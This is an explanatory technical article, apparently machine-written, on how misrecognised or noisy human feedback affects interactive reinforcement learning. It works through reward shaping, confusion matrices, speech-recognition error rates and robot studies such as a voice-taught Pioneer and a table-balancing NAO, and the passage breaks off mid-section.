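# Noisy and Misrecognised Human Feedback in Interactive Reinforcement Learning

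## How human feedback reaches a learning agent, and how it gets misread

In interactive reinforcement learning, a person gives feedback or advice to an agent, such as a robot or a game character, while it learns. Some systems collect input through buttons. Others let people speak, point or wear sensors, and these need a recogniser, a component that turns sound, movement, text or brain signals into a label such as "good", "bad" or "go left". Recognisers make mistakes, and the agent learns from the label even when it differs from what the person meant. The damage depends partly on how often the label is wrong and partly on what the agent does with a doubtful or missing one.

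### Reinforcement learning in one update

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error. At each step it is in some state (a description of its situation), takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number scoring the result. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) measures a policy by the reward it collects over the long run, so an action with no immediate reward can still be good. Many agents store a value Q(s,a) for each state s and action a. This value estimates the total reward that will follow from taking a in s and acting well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones.

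Q-learning, a standard algorithm, corrects one of these values after every step:

new Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the "max" term is the highest value of any action available there. The learning rate α sets how far one step can move the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal used α = 0.3 and γ = 0.75 for Sophie, a simulated kitchen robot that 18 people tried to teach to bake a cake.

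In an example with those settings, a robot putting away dishes pushes a cup towards the edge of a shelf. The value of "push" in this state is 0.50, the task gives no reward on this step, and the best action in the next state has a value of 0.40. The bracket comes to 0 + 0.75 × 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.20. Multiplying by 0.3 gives −0.06, so the value of "push" falls to 0.44. The agent usually picks the action with the highest value, so enough small corrections will change what it does.

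### Feedback, advice and two ways to use them

Evaluative feedback is a judgement of what the agent has just done. It can be a number between −1 and 1, a choice between "correct" and "wrong", or a word like "Bravo!". Najar and Chetouani list systems that receive it through buttons, speech, gestures and brain signals. The agent has to link the feedback to an action it has already taken. If a person says "bad" after a robot pushes something, the robot can learn that pushing was a mistake, but not what it should have done instead.

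Advice, in the narrow sense, is an instruction about what to do next, such as "lift it". Researchers use the word loosely. Najar and Chetouani use "advice" for both kinds of input and call such an instruction "guidance", while *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) separates "evaluative" from "informative" advice. If the robot obeys advice directly, a misread "left" can immediately send it right, whereas a misread verdict changes a stored value first and behaviour later.

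Reward shaping adds the person's feedback to the reward from the task. Najar and Chetouani write this as R′ = R + Rʰ, where Rʰ is the person's feedback. If "bad" counts as −1, the bracket in the dish example becomes −1.20 and the value of "push" drops from 0.50 to 0.14. Q-learning passes values back from each state to the ones before it, so the feedback eventually also affects the values of the actions that led up to the push. TAMER, a related method, drops the task's reward and has the agent choose the action it predicts the person will reward most.

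Policy shaping uses feedback as evidence about which action is right, rather than as reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Advise, an early Bayesian method of this kind, as treating feedback as direct labels on the policy. The agent keeps two sets of probabilities over its actions, one learned from the task and one inferred from the person's feedback, and merges them, for example by multiplying them. Suppose task experience gives "push" 0.6 and "lift" 0.4, while the person's feedback gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The products are 0.12 and 0.32, which rescale to about 0.27 and 0.73, so the agent now favours lifting.

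### One spoken "bad", from microphone to update

The person watches the cup slide and says "bad". A microphone records the word along with the noise of the robot's motors and any other sound in the room. Software checks whether the recording contains speech, a speech recogniser turns the speech into text, and another component matches the text to a label. The label becomes −1, which the agent adds to the reward before it updates. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes human feedback in general as a measurement taken through an interface and then translated into something a learning algorithm can use.

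Each stage can fail. If the speech detector misses a quiet word, or the text comes out as "bat" and matches nothing in the vocabulary, the result is unrecognised input: the person gave a signal but the system produced no label. If the person says "bad" and the system reports "good", the error is a substitution. The reward becomes +1, and the value of "push" rises to 0.74 when it should have fallen to 0.14, a difference of 0.60. Phantom input is a label produced when nobody has spoken. For example, a plate clatters, the recogniser reports "bad", and the value drops to 0.14 when an undisturbed update would have left it at 0.44, a difference of 0.30.

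A confusion matrix sets out how likely each of these errors is. It has a row for every signal the person may intend and a column for every result the recogniser may return. With made-up numbers:

| The person | Reported "good" | Reported "bad" | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| says "good" | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| says "bad" | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| says nothing | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

Each row adds up to 1. This recogniser labels one "bad" in ten as "good" and leaves one in five unlabelled. It also reports feedback in 4% of silences. It handles "good" much better than "bad", which a single accuracy figure would hide. In the last column, a missed "bad" looks the same to the agent as a real silence, unless the recogniser separately reports that it picked up a sound.

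The matrix gives the chance of each label given what the person meant. The agent needs the chance of each meaning given the label, which also depends on how often the person says each word. Suppose that early in training, when most actions are poor, a person gives 80 "bad" verdicts and 20 "good" ones. The recogniser will report about 8 of the "bad" verdicts and about 18 of the "good" ones as "good", so nearly a third of the praise the agent receives is misread criticism. If the person used the two words equally often, that share would be about a tenth.

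### Errors that start with the teacher

People also give wrong, late or inconsistent feedback, and even a perfect recogniser would pass all of it on. Sophie's teachers sent their rewards with a mouse, so no recogniser could misread them, but the rewards still did not fit the algorithm's assumptions about their meaning. The instructions described rewards as feedback, yet 15 of the 18 teachers at some point rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf, apparently to steer Sophie towards it. On average 69.8% of rewards were positive, and this bias was already present in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was doing much right. Sophie also kept acting while the teacher chose a reward, so a reward meant for one action could arrive after the next.

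Inconsistency is harder to establish. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants often gave different ratings to stretches of behaviour that had earned similar rewards from the task. They may have been careless, or they may have cared about something the task's reward leaves out, which is the paper's interpretation. Researchers who simulate imperfect teachers usually model each fault separately. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses one model that flips labels at random, one that overweights the most recent moments, and one that skips some judgements.

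The agent can rarely tell a teacher's mistake from a recogniser's, because it receives only the final label. Suppose a teacher gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time, and the recogniser independently swaps "good" and "bad" 10% of the time. The label is wrong when exactly one of them errs, which happens with probability 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.14. A flawless recogniser paired with a teacher who errs 14% of the time would produce statistically the same labels. The recogniser's confidence, its score for how likely its label is to be right, helps a little because it may drop when a word is muffled, but there is no reason for it to drop when someone clearly says "good" about the wrong action.

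### How often recognisers misread people

In *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Robots Collaborating with Humans*, Mehri Shervedani, Li and colleagues (2023) had twelve healthy adults speak and point to guide a Baxter robot towards a hidden cup or ball, over 75 trials. The system detected 370 of the 469 human inputs (79%) without error. It misdetected 13.64% of pointing gestures, either missing them or assigning the wrong location. It assigned the wrong intent to what the person had said in 15.14% of the human moves, more often than it made transcription errors serious enough to derail part of the task (6.4%).

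The robot still found the object in 96% of trials, but this gives little reason to expect interactive learning to cope as well with such errors. The participants were making requests, not judging the robot, and it had already learned its policy in simulation. It could waste a turn on a misread input but could not learn anything false from it. The study also shows that error rates depend heavily on the setup. Better camera calibration alone had reduced pointing errors from 28.9% in the team's earlier study. A dictionary of similar-sounding words cut serious speech errors on the same recordings from 17.34% to 6.4%.

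Most published figures for speech recognition use the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words the person said. This rate is an imperfect guide to how often a feedback label will be wrong. In *Impact of Experiencing Misrecognition by Teachable Agents on Learning and Rapport*, Asano, Litman and colleagues (2023) studied students who taught ratio problems by voice to a robot called Emma. The word error rate was 22.6%, but recognition errors changed Emma's reply in only 14.6% of turns. In 10.3% of turns, Emma gave a specific reply that didn't match what the student had said, which is similar to a substitution. In 2.6%, Emma fell back on a generic reply, as with unrecognised input, and in 1.7% Emma moved to the next step by accident, which is close to phantom input. Wrong replies were not significantly more frequent for students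 with higher word error rates.

Speech recognition is now very accurate in good conditions. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (2026) reports that the best systems have about 4.4% word error overall, with around 2% on read speech and 5–12% on spontaneous speech. Accuracy falls quickly with distance and noise. In *FFASR*, Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026) played newly recorded sentences through detailed simulations of 14 furnished rooms and tested how well publicly released systems transcribed them. The 15 leading systems averaged 4.4% word error on clean, close speech. Across the rooms, their average was 10.1% when the voice was at least 14 decibels above the background, 20.5% at 8 to 12 decibels and 41.3% at 6 or below. Word error rose by another one to three percentage points when the talker moved about.

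Some robot tests have gone much better. In *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025), three people each gave a robot arm 30 task commands, and the system handled about 98% correctly. *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (2026) reported a character error rate of 7.18% for a user speaking to a robot from about a metre away in loud simulated noise, no worse than the 7.87% for a hand-held microphone. Both tests were small, but they suggest that a short distance and a suitable set-up can remove much of the problem.

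Spoken feedback is often a single word, which can make it harder to recognise. In *Talking to Robots*, Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues (2025) compared four leading speech recognisers and found word error rates of 19–31% on noisy speech. Some of the worst failures came on single-word recordings, where the systems added text that nobody had spoken. Those recordings came from children with a cleft lip and palate, so brevity is not the only possible cause, but systems that rely on short feedback such as "bad" may have the same problem.

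Speech recognisers can also invent text when nobody is speaking. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper large-v3, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, on 301,317 clips without speech, and it returned text for 40.3% of them. About a quarter of these outputs were "thank you", which a feedback system could easily record as praise. In their later tests on mixed recordings, placing a good speech detector in front of Whisper removed nearly all the invented text. However, stricter filtering can also reject more real speech. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, altered Whisper's internal activity to suppress invented text. This cut its frequency on one set of non-speech clips from 44.25% to 1.50%, but also caused 9.69%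 of genuine utterances in clean audiobook recordings to be rejected. A gentler version rejected only 1.85% of the utterances but let through invented text for 8.38% of the clips.

Error rates also differ between speakers. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, comparing a standard accent in each set with the accent the systems recognised least accurately. The average gap in word error rate ranged from 9 percentage points, between Irish and Southern British English, to 26 points, between Vietnamese-accented and mainstream US English. The gap narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. Within the United States, *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) averaged results from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM recognisers and found word error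 rates of 15% for Caucasian American speakers, 20% for African American, 21% for Yakama and 23% for ChicanX speakers. A confusion matrix measured on one group of users can therefore be badly wrong for another, and an agent that relies on it will give too much weight to some teachers' feedback and too little to others'.

### Counted as zero, or discarded

When the recogniser returns no label, the designer must decide how the agent handles that step. The agent can count the input as zero, setting the human reward to 0 and updating as it would after a neutral verdict. Alternatively, it can discard the input, treating the verdict as missing and leaving its estimate of the person's opinion unchanged. The simulated teachers in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* follow the second rule, with skipped judgements becoming gaps in the data. Under simple reward shaping, both rules give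 the same total reward, because adding zero to the task's reward doesn't change it. The rules differ when the agent keeps a separate estimate of what the person thinks, because only the zero counts as another opinion in that estimate.

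## A robot taught by voice that takes every recognised word at face value

The simplest way to treat recogniser errors is to ignore them. In *Dynamic Reward Shaping*, Tenorio-Gonzalez, Morales and Villaseñor-Pineda (2010) did this with a simulated Pioneer, a small wheeled robot, which learned navigation tasks while a person spoke to it in Spanish. The system acted on each word from the Sphinx 3 speech recogniser as if the person had certainly said it. Recognition was wrong about 20% of the time, but the robot still learned much faster with spoken feedback than without it. The researchers argued that learning converges as long as the feedback is correct on average. That claim depends on whether one averages the labels or the rewards attached to them.

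### From a word to a reward

The vocabulary contained commands, such as "left", and judgements. Each judgement had a fixed reward:

| Recognised judgement | Human reward |
|---|---|
| goal reached | +100 |
| "excellent" | +50 |
| "good" | +10 |
| "bad" | −10 |
| "terrible" | −50 |

The system uses these numbers for reward shaping. The robot learns with SARSA, which works like Q-learning except that it replaces the highest value in the next state with the value of the action a′ that the robot actually takes there:

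new Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) + α × [R + Rʰ + γ × Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

One step of training works like this:

1. The robot takes action a in state s and reaches state s′.
2. If the person speaks, Sphinx 3 reports a word. A command tells the robot what to do next, and a judgement sets Rʰ to the number in the table.
3. If the person says nothing, Rʰ is 0 and the robot learns from the task's reward R alone.
4. The robot chooses its next action a′ and updates Q(s,a).

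Nothing in this process allows for the chance that the recogniser was wrong.

The rewards for spoken words can be very large compared with the task's own rewards. In *Human Interaction for Effective Reinforcement Learning*, León, Tenorio and Morales used the same word values to teach a robot arm to pick up and place objects, with task rewards of +100 for reaching the goal, −10 for leaving the working area and −1 for any other step. One "bad" therefore subtracts as much as ten ordinary steps, and two "excellent"s add as much as reaching the goal.

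Suppose a robot with these rewards turns towards a wall and the person says "bad". All the robot's values start at 0 and α is 0.1. If the recogniser identifies the word correctly, the total reward is −11 and the value of the turn falls to −1.1. If it mistakes the word for "excellent", the total is +49 and the value rises to 4.9. If the values in the next state stay at 0, the person would then have to say "bad" four more times, and be recognised correctly each time, to bring the value of the turn below 0.

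### What the navigation trial found

The researchers tested the robot on four navigation tasks, three times each. Average learning time fell from 92.54 without feedback to 24.08 with it, a reduction of 74%. It fell further, to 17.13, when the robot also started from initial traces, which are example runs that a person had guided. On Task 2, learning time was 13 with the noisy recogniser and 7.6 with perfect recognition, so recognition errors made learning take about 70% longer.

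Three repetitions of four tasks give only twelve runs per condition. A reinforcement learner explores partly at random, so its learning time varies from run to run even when nothing else changes. The gap between 92.54 and 24.08 is wide enough that feedback probably did help. The comparison between noisy and perfect recognition is much weaker because it comes from one task, and a single slow run out of three could account for most of the difference. The difference is in the expected direction, but the 70% figure is not a reliable estimate of the effect of recognition errors.

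Learning time also does not measure the quality of the final policy, since a robot can settle quickly on a route that the task's reward alone would not favour.

León and colleagues repeated their robot arm experiment twelve times and found that demonstrations and spoken feedback together greatly shortened learning. They warned that unreliable speech recognition can make the added reward noisy, but their four conditions varied only the demonstrations, the simulated practice and the feedback, not the accuracy of the recogniser.

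### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Even when the recogniser makes no mistakes, adding rewards can change which policy is best. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a short row of positions. An ordinary move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction, that move gives +2 and a move back still gives −1, so each round trip gains 1. With no discounting, an agent that goes back and forth for long enough collects more reward than one that goes to the goal.

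Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add rewards without this risk. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent for the change in potential:

F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based reward shaping. In Klassen's example, the potential rises by 3 with each position along the row, so shaping adds 3 to the reward for a move forward and subtracts 3 for a move back. The round trip now has a total reward of −2, as it did before shaping.

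The same cancellation happens on any path. When the agent adds up its discounted shaping rewards, the potential it gains on entering a state cancels the potential it loses on leaving. Only the first and last terms remain:

total shaping reward = γᵀ × Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

Here T is the number of steps. In a task that never ends, the first term approaches 0 as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task with an end, designers usually set the potential of the final states to 0. Either way, the total depends only on where the agent started, so no policy can increase it. The optimal value of each action a in state s becomes Q(s,a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in that state, the ranking of the actions doesn't change.

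The guarantee covers which policy is best but not how fast the agent finds it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* reports that Gupta and colleagues found settings where potential-based shaping substantially impaired performance. The review also explains that other forms of shaping can be safe if the designer knows more about the task, but no other form based on single transitions is safe in every environment.

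Spoken praise does not normally have this form. To match it, a person who says "good" as the robot approaches a door would have to take back an equivalent amount when it moves away. People tend to praise more than they criticise, as Sophie's teachers did. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Knox and Stone in which 17% of participants kept giving positive feedback to an agent that was playing Tetris terribly. With such praise, a robot can earn more reward by repeating a loop of actions than by reaching the goal. According to *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), earlier research that used human feedback as reward often produced these loops.

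In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to get around the problem with a method that learns a potential from whatever advice a person gives. They believed that starting this potential at 0 would leave the best policy unchanged. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found a flaw in the proof. The learned potential depends on the action as well as the state. Its current value for that action, rather than its starting value of 0, remains after the cancellation and can raise one action above another. Behboudian and colleagues derived a correction that restored the guarantee, but good advice no longer sped up learning when they tested it.

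Their alternative biases the agent towards the advised action early in training, without changing the reward, and gradually reduces this bias to zero. Under the conditions of their proof, the agent ends up with an optimal policy even if the advice was misleading, for example because it was misheard.

Something similar can happen with the Pioneer's method if the person eventually stops speaking, because Rʰ is then 0 on every later step. If the robot keeps exploring for long enough, the task's reward can gradually overwrite the values learned from the feedback. The errors then slow learning but do not determine the final policy. If the feedback continues, its average still affects that policy.

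### When swapped labels average out

A learner that makes many small updates ends up close to the average of the rewards it receives. This makes it possible to replace a noisy reward with its expected value. Suppose "good" is worth +c and "bad" is worth −c, and the recogniser swaps them with probability e. The expected reward when the person says "good" is:

(1 − e) × c + e × (−c) = (1 − 2e) × c

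If the recogniser swaps "good" and "bad" with probability e, and each word carries a reward of size c, then "good" is worth (1 − 2e) × c on average and "bad" is worth −(1 − 2e) × c. If c is 10 and 20% of the words are swapped, "good" is worth +6 on average and "bad" −6. The signal is weaker, but an action that the person praises still earns more on average than one that the person criticises. At e = 0.5 both words are worth 0, and above 0.5 the signal reverses. If the person's feedback were potential-based and errors only reversed its sign, the errors would on average multiply the potential by (1 − 2e). The result would still be a potential, so the best policy would not change.

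This supports the researchers' claim, but only when the rewards are equal and opposite and the error rates are equal. The argument also works best when the person's feedback is the only reward. Ng and colleagues showed that multiplying the whole reward by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, but recognition errors shrink only the human part. If the task also provides a reward, that reward then carries relatively more weight.

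Suppose a task gives a robot a reward of 15 for taking a short route past a vase and 0 for taking a longer one. The person says "bad" to the short route, which adds −10, and "good" to the long one, which adds +10. With perfect recognition, the short route totals 15 − 10 = 5 and the long route totals 10, so the robot learns to avoid the vase. If the speech recogniser swaps the two words 20% of the time, the short route averages 15 − 6 = 9 and the long route averages 6, so the robot learns to go past the vase. The robot prefers the short route whenever the error rate is above one in eight.

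Unequal error rates can also let a robot gain reward from a loop that would lose reward if every word were recognised correctly. With the recogniser in the earlier made-up confusion matrix, and rewards of +10 for "good", −10 for "bad" and 0 for speech it cannot label, an intended "good" gives an average reward of +8.4 and an intended "bad" only −6.0. If each step adds −1, and the person says "good" whenever the robot moves forward and "bad" whenever it moves back, a round trip totals −2 with perfect recognition. With this recogniser, it averages 8.4 − 6.0 − 2 = +0.4.

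Averaging also relies on the person judging an action the same way throughout training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes evidence that people tend to judge an action by whether it improves on the agent's current behaviour, so an action that earned praise early on may get none later. The value that the average is meant to estimate then shifts during training, even if the recogniser makes no errors.

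### When one wrong word outweighs several right ones

The Pioneer's rewards are not all the same size. Suppose the person says "bad", worth −10, and the recogniser reports "excellent", worth +50, 20% of the time. The expected reward is:

0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 50 = +2

The label is right four times out of five, but on average the robot gains from being told that it did badly. The sign changes at e = 1/6, or about 17%, where the two parts cancel. In general, if the intended word is worth x in one direction and the reported word is worth y in the other, the average changes sign at e = x / (x + y). For the rewards in the Pioneer's table, this gives:

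| The person means | The recogniser sometimes reports | Sign changes at |
|---|---|---|
| "bad" (−10) | "good" (+10) | 1/2 |
| "bad" (−10) | "excellent" (+50) | 1/6 |
| "bad" (−10) | goal reached (+100) | 1/11 |
| "good" (+10) | "terrible" (−50) | 1/6 |
| "terrible" (−50) | "good" (+10) | 5/6 |

A change of sign does not always change the robot's choice. If the recogniser always hears "good" correctly, a praised action is still worth +10, while a criticised action is worth +2. The robot therefore still ranks the praised action first, but it now ranks the criticised action above one that received no comment, which is worth 0. The criticised action would be worth more than the praised one only if the error rate passed one third.

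An error rate below the limit can still do damage in a short training session. If the recogniser turns one "bad" in ten into "excellent", the expected reward is −4, which is correctly negative. But suppose the person says "bad" five times about the same action. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. One error makes the total positive, since the four correct labels give −40 and the mistaken one gives +50. Over thousands of repetitions the average reward would approach −4, but few people would criticise the same action that often.

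These calculations show that the rewards must be correct on average, and that a majority of correct labels is not enough. Giving every positive word the same reward, and every negative word the opposite one, would move the limit back to one half, but the person could no longer express strong approval or disapproval. A designer who knows the error rates can instead adjust the rewards to compensate. The calculations do not show that the Pioneer learned anything false, because "bad" and "excellent" do not sound much alike in English or Spanish, and the 20% error figure may be spread over many words, including commands.

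### Binary feedback at known error rates

Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, tested the symmetrical case in simulation. In one task, a robot sorted eight objects by whether they were plain or patterned. In the other, it found its way through a maze. A simulated teacher judged every action as correct (+1) or wrong (−1), and the researchers reversed a set share of these judgements at random. They ran 1,000 training sessions for each condition. The table gives the 99th percentile of the number of steps to convergence, so it describes close to the worst case:

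| Error rate | Sorting, feedback only | Sorting, feedback and task reward | Maze, feedback only | Maze, feedback and task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 503 | 503 | 393 | 393 |
| 0.1 | 892 | 859 | 871 | 729 |
| 0.3 | 4,065 | 4,184 | 5,681 | 5,163 |
| 0.5 | no convergence | no convergence | no convergence | no convergence |

At an error rate of 0.3, learning still worked in nearly every session. When the sorting robot also used the task's reward, it failed in 12 of 1,000 sessions. However, learning was about 8 times slower than with perfect feedback in the sorting task and 14 times slower in the maze. Errors at this rate reduce the average signal to 40% of its full strength, which alone would suggest a slowdown of only 2.5 times. The rest of the slowdown probably comes from the randomness of the errors, since an unlucky run of wrong judgements takes many correct ones to undo.

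At 0.5, the feedback carries no information, and learning failed even with the task's reward added. With the task's reward alone, 99% of the maze sessions converged within about 25,000 steps, so random feedback was worse than none. Feedback came after every action in these tests, and each judgement was as large as the reward for reaching the goal. Najar and colleagues expected the task's reward to have more effect if feedback were less frequent.

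They also tried adding instructions whose meaning the robot had to work out, such as a gesture for "turn left". These instructions were always correct. Adding them made learning much faster at an error rate of 0.3, cutting the number of steps for the maze from 5,681 to 135. At an error rate of 0.5, most sessions still failed, even when the robot also had the task's reward.

The robot in these simulations stored feedback as a preference for each action instead of adding it to the reward. Each judgement moved the preference up or down by 0.1. The robot kept these preferences separate from its estimate of future rewards, so feedback about one action did not spread to the actions before it, and a loop could not build up value as it can for the Pioneer. The (1 − 2e) calculation still applies, because each judgement moves the preference in the right direction by 0.1 × (1 − 2e) on average.

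The limit of 0.5 also depends on the teacher having one preferred action in every state and judging each action immediately, and on errors being independent and equally likely for praise and criticism. A real recogniser with a similar overall error rate could be much more harmful. Suppose it misreads 60% of one person's "bad"s as "good" but only 2% of their "good"s as "bad". If the person uses both words equally often, 31% of the labels are wrong, which is close to the level at which learning still worked in the simulations, but the robot receives most of this person's criticism as praise.

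## A table-balancing robot that counts unrecognised speech as no feedback

When a speech recogniser cannot make out a phrase, a system can ignore it instead of acting on a guess. Jeon, Kim and Kang (2021) used this rule in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Table Balancing Robot*, where NAO, SoftBank's small humanoid robot, learned to keep a table level while a person raised or lowered it. The system recorded unrecognised phrases as "none", and the robot then learned from the task's reward alone. This rule cannot turn praise into criticism, but it weakens any feedback that the recogniser often misses, which can change the policy the robot learns.

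### From a picture and a phrase to one reward

The "table" was a box measuring 31 × 23 × 6 cm. The person could hold it still or move it up or down, a little or a lot. NAO photographed it with its lower camera, then chose one of five movements to make with its knees.

A camera can produce too many different pictures for the robot to store a separate value for each one. NAO therefore used a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes a picture and estimates the value of every action. After each action, the program adjusted the network to bring its estimate closer to the Q-learning target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, or just the reward if the episode has ended. The discount factor γ was 0.9, and the next action's value came from a copy of the network that the program refreshed every five steps. Because all pictures share one network, a single piece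 of feedback can also change the values of actions in similar pictures.

The robot received a reward of +0.5 for a level table and −0.3 for any other position. It received −0.5 for a movement that made no sense in the situation, such as going down when the person had raised the table a lot.

Google's speech-to-text service turned the person's spoken feedback into text, and Google's sentiment analysis then scored the text between −1 (negative) and 1 (positive). "Well done" scored 0.8, "Fine" 0.6, "Try again" −0.5 and "That is not how you do it" −0.699. The system added this score to the task's reward, so the robot received a reward of 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 for a level table followed by "Well done", but only 0.5 if the recogniser missed the phrase.

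Sentiment analysis let people use any phrase they liked, whereas the Pioneer robot had a fixed list of words. But a fixed list also filters out some recognition errors, because a badly misheard phrase will often match nothing and produce no label. A sentiment analyser scores almost any text, including a wrong transcript. The "none" rule therefore helps only when the system detects that recognition has failed, and Jeon and colleagues do not explain how it did so.

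### Errors in the recogniser

The researchers tested the speech recogniser and the sentiment analyser on 100 short phrases, half positive and half negative. The recogniser got 86% of the phrases right, and the analyser averaged 96% over three tests. If the two kinds of error are independent, about 83% of phrases pass through both stages correctly.

The researchers did not report how many of the speech errors (14%) were unrecognised phrases and how many were substitutions. The sentiment errors (4%) also reached the robot as ordinary feedback, so the trial tested a mixture of missing and incorrect feedback in unknown proportions.

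### Early feedback helped more than periodic feedback

Each training run lasted 20,000 episodes, and the person gave feedback in 100 of them. With early feedback, these were 100 consecutive episodes near the start. With periodic feedback, the person spoke 10 times in every 2,000 episodes. Training took place in simulation. Each episode used a randomly chosen picture of the table, and the person spoke into a microphone. The researchers also demonstrated the system on a physical NAO.

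They did 30 runs for each setting and counted how many reached the optimal policy, meaning one that always leads to a level table. They also compared several optimisers, which are procedures for deciding how much to adjust each part of the network:

| Optimiser | No feedback | Early feedback | Periodic feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 80% | 86% | 80% |
| Adam | 73% | 96% | 60% |
| Adagrad | 43% | 56% | not reported |
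| Adadelta | 63% | 76% | not reported |

With Adam, early feedback raised the number of successful runs from 22 to 29 out of 30. If feedback had no effect, a difference this large would appear in only about 3% of such comparisons. The gains with the other three optimisers were two to four runs each, which could easily be chance, but all three improved. Across all four optimisers, 78 of 120 runs succeeded without feedback and 95 of 120 with early feedback.

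Periodic feedback with Adam succeeded in 18 runs. This is clearly worse than early feedback but only four fewer than with no feedback, so the trial gives little reason to think periodic feedback did harm.

Jeon and colleagues saw the network's error jump repeatedly during training with periodic feedback, and concluded that the occasional feedback had disturbed learning. The error jumps because, once the network has learned that a level table is worth 0.5, a "Well done" moves the target to 1.3. The difference of 0.8 gives a squared error of 0.64, and the network shifts towards a value that is wrong for the thousands of episodes without feedback. Early in training, the network has no settled values to disturb, and it has almost 19,900 episodes left to correct itself.

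Recognition errors are not needed to explain this. A phrase the recogniser misses leaves the target at 0.5, so it causes no jump.

The researchers concluded that spoken feedback can help despite recognition errors, and the results with early feedback support that. No run used perfect recognition, so the results do not show how much harm the errors did. With Adam and early feedback, the harm must have been small on this measure, since only one of the 30 runs failed. With Adagrad, 13 runs failed, and better recognition might have prevented some of those failures.

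The trial was also an easy test for the "none" rule. The person's feedback agreed with the task's reward and affected only 0.5% of the episodes. The task's reward alone was enough to teach the right policy in many runs, and there was plenty of time for it to correct any distortion from missed phrases.

A follow-up study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Cooperative Robot Using Facial Feedback* (Jeon, Kang and Kang, 2022), replaced speech with facial expressions. The person again gave feedback in 100 consecutive episodes near the start. This early feedback again did better than none with every optimiser, but the benefit varied widely. The success rate rose from 73.3% to 76.6% with Adam, a difference of only one run in 30, and from 43.3% to 70% with Adagrad. Given this variation, the 96% figure may be partly due to luck.

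This system also assigned no expression a value of 0. A happy, pleased or surprised face counted as +0.5, an angry, sad or displeased one as −0.5, and a neutral, calm or sleepy one as −0.3. The person used the last group when the robot failed to level the table. The estimator scored each face for pleasantness and arousal, with typical errors of 0.26 and 0.23. In one set of examples, a surprised face scored 0.12 and 0.31, while a neutral face scored 0.03 and 0.15. A typical error could therefore turn +0.5 into −0.3, so a neutral label was not a safe default. Jeon, Kang and Kang suggested that a future robot could learn when to discard an expression based on how reliable the reading is.

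### Random misses weaken feedback without reversing it

The 2021 trial did not isolate the effect of the "none" rule. The calculations below isolate it with simple arithmetic, but they are illustrative and did not come from the robot.

Suppose the person says "Well done" (+0.8) when the table is level and "Try again" (−0.5) when it is not. With perfect recognition, the right action earns 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 and the wrong one earns −0.3 − 0.5 = −0.8, a gap of 2.1.

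Now suppose that the recogniser misses 14% of phrases at random and the system counts them as zero:

right action: 0.5 + 0.86 × 0.8 = 1.188

wrong action: −0.3 + 0.86 × (−0.5) = −0.73

The gap is now about 1.92, so the robot learns from a slightly weaker signal, but the two actions stay in the same order. Even if the recogniser missed every phrase, the task's reward alone would leave a gap of 0.8 in the right direction.

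Substitutions do twice as much damage as missed phrases at the same rate, because each one removes the person's feedback and adds the opposite. If the system scored 14% of the "Well done"s as −0.5 and 14% of the "Try again"s as +0.8, the gap would shrink to about 1.74. This is a good reason to record "none" rather than guess when the recogniser's confidence is very low.

In general, if the person's feedback on an action is worth h and the robot recognises it with probability p, the feedback adds p × h on average. When p is the same for every action and phrase, the rule multiplies all of the person's feedback by the same number, so the feedback alone would still rank the actions in the same order. But as in the vase example, the feedback counts for less relative to the task's reward, which can change the robot's choice.

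### Unequal hearing can make the worse action win

A speech recogniser is unlikely to miss feedback at a constant rate. The robot's motors may drown out the person during some movements but not others, or the robot may move away from the person. In Saini and colleagues' simulated rooms, such changes quickly reduced accuracy.

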